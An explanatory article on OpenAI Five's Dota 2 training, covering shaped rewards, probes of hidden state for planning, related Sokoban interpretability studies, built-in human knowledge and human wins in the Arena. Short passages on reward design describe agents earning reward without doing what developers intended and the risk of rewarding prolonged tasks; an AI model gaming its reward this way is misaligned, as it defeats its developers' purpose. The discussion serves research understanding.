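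### What the reward may have encouraged

A behaviour is emergent if training produces it without anyone scripting it, demonstrating it to the network or setting a reward specifically for it. Creep blocking in the two-against-two model clearly qualifies, while farming barely does because the agent was rewarded directly for gold and experience. Most of the other examples fall in between, since the agent was rewarded for some of their results but not for the behaviour itself.

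| Behaviour | How the reward may have encouraged it | What the reward left open |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing runes | Gold earned reward, and each hero's reward fell by the enemies' average | When to enter enemy territory |
| Five-hero pushes | An outermost tower gave every hero as much reward as 375 gold | Whether to group, when, and which tower to attack |
| Trading safe lanes | Gold that the enemy failed to earn helped the agent's team | Which lanes to control |
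| Early gold for supports | A unit of gold earned the same reward whichever hero collected it | Who should have priority |
| Attacks at low health | Kills brought gold and experience | When a kill was worth the risk |
| Creep blocking | Safer farming brought more gold and experience | The blocking itself |

The supports' early gold may therefore have been less of a discovery than it looked, since the reward encouraged supports to farm when team spirit was low. The later shift of gold toward the strongest heroes is harder to explain this way. With full team spirit, the immediate reward for gold was the same whichever hero collected it, so concentrating the gold could increase the reward only through later effects, such as stronger fights and more destroyed towers.

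The attacks at low health went against part of the reward. A hero with a fraction x of its full health received credit for health worth

x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴

Falling from full health to 75% reduced the reward by about 0.25, falling from 25% to zero reduced it by about 0.93, and dying reduced it by another 1. Health was therefore worth more when little of it was left, and the agent had to learn when an attack was still worthwhile. This did not necessarily require much foresight, because the program received the exact health of every visible unit at each step.

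OpenAI trained a five-hero agent only on winning and losing. It played the start of the game worse than agents trained with the full reward, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end. Agents can therefore learn to fight as a group without intermediate rewards, which seem to have mattered more for early play.

Descriptions of strategy can also make behaviour sound more deliberate than it was. One Dota 2 hero can fire shrapnel over an area, and for a time OpenAI Five's input did not include where the shrapnel was. Its heroes still learned to walk out of the shrapnel, because their health was falling, but they did not learn to avoid walking into it. A spectator who saw only the escape might have thought the program recognised the danger zone.

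### Reading the hidden state

Berner and colleagues raise the question of whether their agent plans ahead. A hero that destroys a tower may have been heading for it for a minute, or it may have attacked whatever was most rewarding from one second to the next. Raiman and colleagues investigated this by examining the network's internal values.

They first chose pairs of items, actions or heroes with similar functions and compared the network's embeddings of them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. All pairs started out equally dissimilar. After about 5,000 versions of the network, the chosen pairs were clearly more similar. Their similarity levelled off at around 30,000 versions, while the average over all pairs stayed near 0.03. The network had learned which items, actions and heroes work alike. This helps it generalise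 but is not evidence of planning.

To look for evidence of planning, OpenAI used small networks, called hidden-state decoders, that predicted a hero's next targets from the main network's hidden state. Other decoders predicted where the hero would go, or whether it would soon get a kill or die. OpenAI stopped the decoders' training signal from reaching the main network, so they could read the hidden state but not change what it stored. The exception was the win predictor, which had a very small influence on the main network.

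A tower might fall long after a 34-second training segment ended, so Raiman and colleagues built the decoders' labels with a rule that works backwards from the end of each segment:

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise, and y_t is the label. The decay factor γ was 1 − 1/900, which gives a horizon of two minutes. As with the win predictor, the decoder's own prediction at the end of a segment replaces a missing label. For rewards, which can occur repeatedly, the rule sums them instead: y_t = γ · y_{t+1} + x_t.

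Suppose a tower will fall in 40 seconds, or 300 steps, and the segment ends in 100 steps. The tower will then be 200 steps from falling, so an accurate decoder will predict γ²⁰⁰, about 0.80. The label for the current step is that prediction times γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.72. This equals γ³⁰⁰, the label the rule would give if it had the whole game.

### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They converted each prediction to a yes or no using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. For each destroyed building, they then looked for the earliest correct prediction. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and the decoders could predict a building's destruction further in advance when they used hidden states from later in training.

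The upper end of that range may partly reflect the method. The label values shrink as an event gets further away, so with a threshold of 0.5, for example, even a perfect decoder could not predict an event more than 83 seconds ahead. Measuring lead time from the earliest correct prediction also favours longer times, because that prediction counts even if the decoder stops making it soon afterwards.

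The decoders' accuracy did not always rise with the agent's skill. Accuracy here means recall, the share of events that a decoder predicted, and F1, which also penalises false alarms. Predictions of which enemy buildings the team would destroy peaked after about 10,000 versions. Rerun kept improving long after that, so much of its progress came without more accurate predictions of its own attacks. Predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training.

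During the first game against OG, the win predictor's estimate closely tracked events. It fell after about five minutes, when OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes and gathered its team in the middle lane, and its estimated chance of winning was 95%. When OpenAI replayed the game through successive versions of Rerun, their estimates gradually approached the original agent's, although Rerun was trained separately.

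Before the first game of the August 2018 benchmark, an earlier version had also estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although the line-ups looked about even to human observers. OpenAI reported that the system won that game and the second, for which its estimate was 76.2%. It lost the third, as it had forecast, but three games are too few to check whether such percentages are accurate.

In the first game of the OG match, the building decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, OpenAI Five was about to destroy those towers, and the predictions also included towers inside OG's base. Twenty-nine seconds after that, the team attacked the base towers. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the team had reached it, and the predictions also included a tower on the left side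 of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an OG hero arrived to defend the base tower, and the decoders no longer predicted an attack on it.

Berner and colleagues found a similar change in the first game. As two of the program's heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, the decoders predicted a rising chance that they would help destroy it. That chance fell to zero after OG's heroes chased them away. Half a minute later, the program's creeps destroyed the tower without the two heroes' help.

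### Forecasts without plans

These examples look like plans that change with the situation, as Raiman and colleagues interpret them. But a decoder can predict an attack even if nothing in the network represents the attack as a goal. Suppose a policy has learned to walk toward the nearest damaged tower whenever three teammates are close by. An observer who knows this can predict the tower's fall a minute in advance, even though the policy only responds to what is nearby.

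The training method makes such predictions likely, whether or not the network uses them to choose actions. Learning the value function trains the LSTM to store whatever helps predict reward, including information about which towers will soon fall.

The decoders also predicted events the agent was not trying to cause, including enemy attacks and the deaths of its own heroes. In one case, a decoder predicted that a hero would die, but the hero narrowly escaped. Since the decoders can predict a team's misfortunes as well as its own attacks, a correct prediction does not show that the agent planned the event.

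Raiman and colleagues also did not report how well a decoder would do with only the game observations as input. Five heroes walking toward a tower reveal a lot about what will happen next. The decoders also had several layers, so they could have computed part of the answer themselves rather than reading it from the hidden state.

The forecasts can be useful even if they are not plans. In a cooperative game at the OG event, predictions of where the other heroes were going helped the people playing alongside the program to coordinate. Another forecast, each hero's expected wealth rank in the team, affected play only because a person had connected it to a hand-written script that decided which heroes should buy shared items such as wards.

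### A plan that researchers could edit

A stronger test is to change the supposed plan inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Researchers have done this with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agents use a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Like OpenAI Five, they were trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so they have no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. DRC's memory stores a set of values for each square of the board, which makes it much easier to search the memory for a plan.

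Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for plans with linear probes, which only add up weighted values and so can do little planning themselves. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given the board.

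Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait five steps before its first move. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board had changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation. In some puzzles, the decoded route for a box first led through an impassable spot and then changed to a longer route that worked. This suggests that the network was evaluating its plans.

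Finally, they edited the memory at particular squares:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of values stored for a square, and w is the list that the probe associates with a future move. In puzzles built with a short and a long route, the researchers marked the short route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as its next direction. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded less often, in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's, so the plans affected what the agent did.

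Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, call a plan "causally represented" if it passes two tests. A simple model must be able to read the plan from the network, and changing the network's state must change the agent's actions in the way the model predicts. The two tests gave very different results on standard hard puzzles.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy of the prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended | Success if any alternative counted |
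|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box would move | 86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction in which the agent would move | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the information it used rarely changed what the agent did. If the researchers had only measured accuracy, as Raiman and colleagues did with OpenAI Five, the next box would have looked like part of the agent's plan. The box directions passed both tests, and their probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

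A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the memory for only one square at a time, so the memory for the other squares could still contain the old plan. This may explain why their edits to the agent's direction rarely worked, while similar edits by Bush and colleagues, who changed several squares at every step in simpler puzzles, often did.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle, even though every step reduced its reward. When they forced it to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to circle to gain time for more computation. This is further evidence of planning, because an agent that only reacted to the board would gain nothing by returning to the same position.

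### How the network builds its plan

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network directly instead of using probes. They found that some values in its memory, which they call path channels, represent future moves in a particular direction. A high value for "right" on a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased the 59 path channels at each step, the agent's success rate fell by 58%. It fell by 41% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, but by only 11% when they erased 37 other channels.

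The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and remove it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best. The later study showed competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them.

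It also explains some of the failed edits. The probes had used both values that carried the plan and values that were only correlated with it. Directly editing the path channels changed the agent's direction in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits made with the earlier probe.

OpenAI Five's network passed its input through a single LSTM layer once per step. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a network can spread the computation needed for a plan over time. The study compared two-layer and four-layer recurrent agents playing Sokoban. At first, probes could read a more complete plan from the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and both played almost equally well. The researchers did not edit these plans, so the comparison concerns only what the probes could read.

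Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela's network also represents future moves and that interfering with these representations affects its choice of move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this look-ahead up to seven moves but found that it depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead even when it works. Leela is a less direct comparison with OpenAI Five than the Sokoban agents, because it was built for use with a search through possible moves.

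### Did OpenAI Five plan?

The Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce a plan that controls an agent's actions, but not that it did so in OpenAI Five. A Sokoban board is fully visible and changes only when the player moves, so a plan made at the start can remain valid to the end. In Dota 2, opponents constantly interfere, so a policy that reacts well may gain less from a detailed plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

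OpenAI Five's hidden state contained information about which buildings its heroes would attack, often 30 to 90 seconds before the attack. Raiman and colleagues did not edit the hidden state, so we don't know whether the heroes used that information.

An experiment like those in Sokoban could test this. Researchers could pause a game in which the decoders predict an attack on the top tower, change the five heroes' hidden states until the decoders predict an attack on the bottom tower, and let the game continue. For comparison, they would also need to make random changes of the same size, since any disturbance might send the heroes elsewhere. If the heroes went to the bottom tower much more often than after random changes, the prediction would have been part of a plan. If they still went to the top tower, the prediction could have been a by-product of estimating future reward, though the agent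 could still have a plan stored in some other form.

Such causal experiments are harder to design than probes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, for example, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but withheld the answers. The AI agents recovered 76% of the original findings on average. They did best at finding information that probes could read, and struggled to use it to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour.

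## Was it really trained without human data?

OpenAI Five started with random parameters and trained only on games it played itself, so OpenAI's phrase "no human data" is correct in the sense that the system did not learn its strategies by copying people. The phrase is almost correct even in the stricter sense that no information from human games entered training, with one exception that Berner and colleagues mention in a footnote. But the system contained a great deal of human knowledge, which is easy to forget when reading OpenAI's claim that it "teaches itself Dota from scratch".

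Researchers had already argued about this distinction over AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games. The AI company DeepMind announced it in a paper titled *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that DeepMind's programmers had built in the rules of Go, a method of searching through moves, and network layers suited to the board. In Marcus's account, a system's abilities depend on its experience and on its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing a problem, and removing human games changes only the experience.

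### The exception

A script bought OpenAI Five's items from a fixed list for each hero. During training, OpenAI randomly removed items from these lists and inserted others so that the agents would learn to use, and play against, a wider range of items. It drew the inserted items from the distribution of what people usually buy for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, no other part of the system relied on data from human games.

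This exception is small because purchase statistics show which items are popular, but not when to use them, where to stand or whom to attack. In matches against people, the heroes went back to their fixed item lists. The statistics probably helped mainly by preparing the agents for items that human opponents were likely to use.

Human games also influenced training indirectly, through the people running it. In August 2017, the professional Pajkatt beat the one-on-one bot by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. In response, OpenAI added that purchase list to the ones the bot trained with, though the bot never trained on a recording of the game. OpenAI described its approach as self-play plus "small amounts of 'coaching'".

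### What people built in

The table lists the main human contributions to the five-hero system and the evidence on how much each one mattered.

| Part of the system | What people supplied | Evidence of its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for gold, towers and other intermediate results | Agents learned without it, but much more slowly |
| Items | A shopping list for each hero and rules for restocking | Unknown, because OpenAI never removed the script |
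| Spells | The order in which each hero improves its spells | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Courier and backpack | Rules for delivering items and choosing which to keep ready | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Buyback | A script until December 2018 | The network took over the decision |
| Inputs and action filters | Selected and calculated data, and rules hiding impossible actions | No published test |
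| Starting strength and Roshan's health | Random variation in training games | Encouraging results in the one-on-one game, but no controlled test |
| Lane assignments | Penalties for leaving an assigned lane | Little benefit |
| Training settings | Repeated adjustments by hand | Rerun needed only four scheduled changes |

The scripts handled decisions that human players consider important. Each hero has four spells, and the scripts upgraded them in a fixed order. They also bought most items in a fixed order and, until a certain point in the game, replaced consumables such as healing items as the heroes used them up. A hero can keep six items ready for use and three more in a backpack, and a simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones ready. The network decided when to use an item or a spell, but it did not choose which items a hero owned.

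OpenAI originally wrote the item and spell lists for the scripted bot it used as a baseline. Berner and colleagues credit a player known as Tortedelini (Michael Cohen) with guides and item builds, and Adam Michalik with a strategy for saving for buybacks. These lists condensed what people had learned from years of playing Dota 2, so the system benefited from human experience without training on human replays.

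After its defeats at The International in August 2018, OpenAI wrote that it needed "to remove the last pieces of scripted logic". It gave the network control of buybacks that December but kept the scripts for items, spells, the backpack and the courier. Berner and colleagues explain that replacing each script took engineering work and could destabilise training. An agent might quickly learn never to use a new action, and then never find the few situations in which it helps. They believe the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but they saw no reason to remove them once it had reached a superhuman level.

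Some indirect evidence suggests that the purchases mattered. Berner and colleagues expected a team with randomly chosen items to play worse, because the standard lists were "carefully crafted". In the matches of early August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a team normally shares one that can be killed. OpenAI wrote that the program developed its high-pressure style because couriers constantly delivered healing items, so its heroes rarely had to return to base to heal. Item supply could therefore shape the whole strategy. The network might have learned to manage it, but only by finding good combinations among hundreds of items, many of which help only much later.

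The choice of heroes depended less on human opinion. Before a match, OpenAI used the network's win predictor to estimate the result for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from the pool of 17 heroes. A drafting program then picked heroes by minimax, a search method that chooses the option with the best result against the opponent's strongest reply. People wrote the search, but the estimates came from self-play. The hero Sniper was rated highly, as it was by human players, but Earthshaker was rated lower than human players rated it because the agents had trouble with the geometry of one of its spells.

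People also did some of the network's perception for it. The input included the earliest and latest times at which Roshan could reappear, and how soon a projectile would hit. Scripts estimated other values that the game does not display, such as whether a particular enemy was attacking the hero. A human player can work these things out from the screen but has to learn how. Similarly, the action filters excluded spells that were still recharging, so the network did not have to learn that it could not cast them.

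### The shaped reward

The reward gave the most explicit guidance on how to play. OpenAI's team wrote it at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and later made only minor changes. The table lists some of the reward amounts before any adjustments.

| Result | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | +6 | every hero on the team |
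| Taking the item that Roshan drops | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | +2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | the hero that gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience | +0.2 | the hero that gained it |
| Denying a creep | +0.15 | the hero that denied it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero that made the kill |
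| Dying | −1 | the hero that died |

OpenAI set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the total reward would otherwise have been too large. The reward for destroying a barracks started out larger than the one for winning, but every reward except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 1.3.

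Even so, intermediate results could count for nearly as much as victory. A team that collects 10,000 more gold than its opponent about 20 minutes into a game is usually in firm control. That lead is 2,000 gold per hero, which was worth 12 points at the listed rate and 4.3 after the reduction for game time, compared with 5 for winning.

In theory, it is possible to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this works if the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form

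F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each situation, and γ is the discount factor. Over a game of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

because all the values in between cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of the game, the total is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can guide learning but cannot make a worse policy look better.

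Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea but note that the guarantee does not apply to it. The gold reward shows why. Suppose Φ were 0.006 times the gold a hero holds. Ignoring the discount, a hero that gained 100 gold and then lost it by dying would receive 0.6 and then lose 0.6. Under OpenAI's rule, the hero kept the 0.6. The health reward was closer to the proper form, because a hero that took damage lost the credit it had received for healing.

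*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus outside this form can change how an agent prefers to play. Repeatable bonuses are riskier because they can reward an agent for prolonging the task. OpenAI reduced this danger by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams ignored each other and gathered gold at the same rate, neither would gain anything. A team gathering gold faster than its opponents could still earn more reward by delaying its victory, although discounting and the reduction in rewards over game time limited the benefit.

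### When reward and winning came apart

The 128 parameters left over from OpenAI's abandoned experiment with team spirit suggest that the shaped reward did not always point toward winning. They formed a fixed list, E, which the network attached to its ordinary inputs about the state of the game, g_r. The next layer multiplied both by its weights W and added constants B:

W[g_r, E] + B

Since E stayed the same throughout every game, it had the same effect as changing the constants to

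B′ = W[0, E] + B

The network could therefore have had the same abilities without E. Arbitrary changes to a trained network almost always make it worse, and the agent did get worse when OpenAI changed E in random directions. But when a team member set E to zero, which was also an arbitrary change, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one.

Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward, and the size of the rewards makes that plausible. Once the enemy's reward was subtracted, a win was worth +5 and a loss −5, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% added an average of 0.5 per game. A hero would lose the same amount by falling 83 gold further behind its opponents early in the game. A change that won slightly more games but collected slightly less gold could therefore leave the total reward unchanged, and training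 would not have favored it. This would explain why training did not find the improvement, but not why zero was better than other values, which Berner and colleagues could not explain.

Gaps between the reward and what developers want are common in reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including several in which a system earned its reward without doing what was intended. The gap in OpenAI Five was milder, because maximising its reward still produced an agent that beat the world champions.

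The reward did not need to be right in every detail. In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed that the code behind its wins over amateur teams had several bugs, including one that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25. OpenAI also never tuned the formula for valuing health. The reward was thus a rough guide written by experienced players, a weaker form of human help than a reward refined over many training runs.

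### Training on wins and losses alone

In a small run, OpenAI trained a five-hero agent only on winning and losing. It raised the agent's horizon from 180 seconds to an hour so that the game's result would still affect how the agent learned from its actions at the start of the game.

This agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for the scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat OG. An agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of the time, and this agent was about six such gaps above the scripted bot and twelve below the OG version. It also learned much more slowly than a run with the shaped reward. The run was small, so 155 may not have been the agent's limit, but the experiment does not show whether such an agent could reach professional level.

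The experiment also removed only one kind of human help. The two runs had the same settings except for the reward and the horizon, so the agent still had the scripted purchases, calculated inputs and action filters.

OpenAI had also trained a version of its one-on-one bot only on winning and losing. In June 2018, it reported that this version reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while its best one-on-one bot reached 90. Training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. These ratings are on a different scale from the five-hero ratings, where a scripted bot that loses to amateurs scores about 105. The experiment used 16 GPUs and 4,500 processor cores, compared with 256 and 60,000 for the main one-on-one system, so part of the 20-point gap may be due to having less computing power.

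More recent evidence suggests that the advantage of shaped rewards can shrink with longer training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a Generals.io agent only on wins and losses, and it beat the best human players. They also trained four agents with shaped rewards and four without. After 24 hours, the agents with shaped rewards led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games against the other group. After 48 hours, the lead was down to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best agent without shaped rewards was ahead of two of the four that had them. They expect the gap to narrow further with more training, but the result may not carry over to Dota 2, where games last some 20,000 steps, compared with about 730 turns in their self-play games.

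Their agent still needed help to get started. A player wins Generals.io by capturing the opponent's base, and an agent moving at random almost never reaches a base at least 17 steps away. The researchers therefore began training with the bases only two to six steps apart and moved them further apart in stages. This meant they didn't have to tell the agent which intermediate results were good, but they still had to design a series of easier games that it could win by chance.

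### Easier and more varied games

For similar reasons, OpenAI randomized parts of its training games. An agent that plays only against itself, always from the same start, may learn one kind of game and play badly in any other. OpenAI gave heroes random differences in starting level, gold, armour, speed and several other properties, and chose the heroes on each team at random.

The best evidence for randomisation comes from the one-on-one bot. According to OpenAI, its first agent beat scripted bots in March 2017 but became confused against people. After OpenAI randomised the strength of the units, the agent began to beat people. Later, when a tester kept beating the bot, OpenAI increased the variation and the tester started to lose. The bot was also improving in other ways at the time, so these before-and-after comparisons do not show how much of the progress came from randomisation.

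Early in training, the agents were far too weak to kill Roshan, so they would have learned to stay away and might never have tried again once they were strong enough. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and its normal level, so even weak teams sometimes killed it and received the reward for its item. This let the agents reach a reward by luck, as the nearby bases did in Generals.io. Berner and colleagues did not publish a test of training without the randomized health, so it is unclear whether the agents would have learned to fight Roshan anyway.

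The lane assignments were closer to instructions on how to play. OpenAI introduced them to stop all five heroes from grouping in one lane. At the start of each training game, it assigned every hero to one or more lanes at random. Until a randomly chosen time, a hero lost 0.15 points for every second it spent outside those lanes, equal to the reward for 25 gold. A hero that spent a minute outside them lost 9 points, nearly twice the reward for winning. But the assignments had little benefit when OpenAI tested them, so the agents probably didn't need at least this piece of human strategic guidance.

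Much of the manual tuning may have been unnecessary too. During the original run, OpenAI changed the training settings whenever progress levelled off, keeping some changes and reversing others. For Rerun, it changed only the learning rate, entropy bonus, team spirit and horizon, following a simple schedule. Rerun still became the stronger agent, but OpenAI had worked out that schedule from ten months of experiments with the original.

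## How did people beat it, and how fair were the matches?

OpenAI Five first lost in public at the August 2018 benchmark, where the audience picked a deliberately weak team for it. According to OpenAI, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 2.9% to 17% at one point, before it lost in the 36th minute. The loss is weak evidence of poor play, because the program had estimated a very low chance of winning with that line-up. It is better evidence of how much the choice of heroes mattered, since the program had won both games with heroes it drafted itself.

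### The defeats at The International

The program played its two games at The International later that month under harder conditions. The opponents were much stronger, and a third party supplied the line-ups, so the program could no longer gain an advantage from drafting. Its heroes also had to share one courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI had started training with this rule only six days before it reported the results, but did not believe the change caused the defeats.

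Berner and colleagues also report that on 18 August, four days before the first match, OpenAI removed some inputs it labelled "cheating" observations. They do not explain what these inputs contained. The program may therefore have had information at the benchmark that its human opponents lacked.

The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* describes the match against paiN Gaming. A third of the way through, OpenAI Five was winning fights and collecting more gold, but it gradually lost its towers. Its heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair and sometimes cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. In the last battle, paiN killed all five heroes, which left the ancient undefended. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) reports that across both matches, OpenAI Five typically kept pace on kills but rarely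 on gold earned over time, and that both human teams amused themselves by trapping its heroes.

Mike Cook, a games AI researcher at Falmouth, tweeted that the bots were "very good at moment-to-moment" but seemed "bad at macro-level decisions", meaning choices such as where to be on the map and what to attack next. TechRadar also quoted Susan Zhang of OpenAI, who said the program had no mechanism for planning more than 14 minutes ahead and that this contributed to its lack of long-term strategy.

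The 14-minute limit on the horizon is unlikely to explain the defeats. The version that beat OG had the same limit, and Rerun surpassed that version with a horizon of six minutes.

OpenAI's view that the program needed more training is better supported. In October it won two long games against Team Lithium with preset line-ups from The International, so it could win such games without drafting, although Team Lithium may have been a weaker opponent. OpenAI later found that the version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. That figure overstates the later version's advantage, because both played on a newer release of Dota 2 that the older one had never trained on.

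The OG match did not settle whether OpenAI Five still had its strategic weakness. gwern asked afterwards whether OpenAI had fixed the program's long-term play or only improved its early game so much that OG never got to test the rest. However, The Register (2019) reported that OG led the first game by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes, and Johan Sundstein, who plays for OG as N0tail, said the team had felt sure of winning it.

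N0tail also thought practice would change the results. *OpenAI Finals* (Irpan, 2019) quotes an interview in which he said OG would win at least one of five further games and, given fifty, would start winning "very very reliably". He believed the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, the part of the map a team can see.

### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against its five-hero system. It knew that people could exploit its one-on-one bot with clever strategies and wanted to find out whether the same was true of this system. Irpan expected someone to find a simple trick that worked, because far more people would be trying than had ever played the system before.

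In this event, called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 different teams. However, the human team abandoned 3,140 of the games it lost, sometimes straight after an unfavourable draft. Without those, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The true win rate probably lies between the two, since most people who quit were losing but a few left for technical or personal reasons.

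Humans first won after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations that they had cheated. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, 115 players were on winning teams. Their average rating was 6,500, and OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games.

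One team did much better and won ten games in a row. ONE Esports gives the fullest account of its method:

- **Avoiding fights.** The players spread out over the lanes and attacked buildings in different places, a strategy called split-pushing, instead of meeting the program's five heroes together.
- **Cutting off creeps.** They killed the program's creeps before these reached their base. Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, so the program's heroes could not easily finish an attack.
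- **Using invisibility.** They used it to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then slip away.
- **Rushing the ancient.** They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The program was slow to defend its ancient, and they destroyed it quickly once they had exposed it.

This is a news site's summary rather than an analysis of the replays, but it fits observations from 2018 that the program was hard to beat in a fight and easier to beat by taking objectives elsewhere. The players had probably found a weakness specific to this opponent, since their streak is hard to attribute to luck or general skill. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and the program had just won twelve games in a row against professional teams.

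They could repeat the strategy because the program did not change. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, and credits two teams with streaks of between three and ten wins. Most teams did not manage this, even though players were sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord. Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. His conclusion is fair, since the strategy worked reliably for only a few skilled teams, but those teams also showed that people could beat the program reliably, which OpenAI had wanted to find out.

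Self-play could explain the gap. In training, both teams used nearly the same policy, which favoured large fights, so the program rarely met an opponent that refused to fight and attacked undefended buildings instead. In the OpenAI team's Reddit Q&A (copied on gwern's site), FakePsyho said that playing only against itself had made the program greatly underestimate how well its own five-hero push worked against people. Self-play could also have made it undervalue strategies that people use well.

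Scripts also caused some of the trouble. Players asked why the heroes sometimes dropped four wards on one spot. The team thought the heroes were making room for better items, since a script bought wards whether or not the network had a use for them. FakePsyho called warding "way worse than expected", which supports N0tail's comment about vision. Brockman distinguished the scripted parts, which more training could not improve, from skills the network could still learn, such as dealing with invisibility.

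### A smaller game

The match rules also limited what opponents could try. The 17 allowed heroes can form 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full 117. OpenAI had started with heroes it expected to be easy to learn, mostly ranged heroes with simple spells. It also excluded the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which let a player control extra units.

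One player in gwern's thread about the OG match argued that the pool lacked the highly mobile heroes people normally use to split-push, which is the usual counter to a team that groups up early. Results from the Arena strengthen this objection, because split-pushing worked there even without those heroes. Another reader pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise the 17-hero version, since no tournament used it. Irpan added that OG was no longer the best team by April 2019. One ranking placed it 11th, although Irpan expected that with more training the program would have beaten the leading teams too.

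The small pool also made the draft easy to solve. There are 6,188 ways to choose the first team from 17 heroes and 792 ways to choose the second from the remaining 12, which gives

6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 pairs of teams

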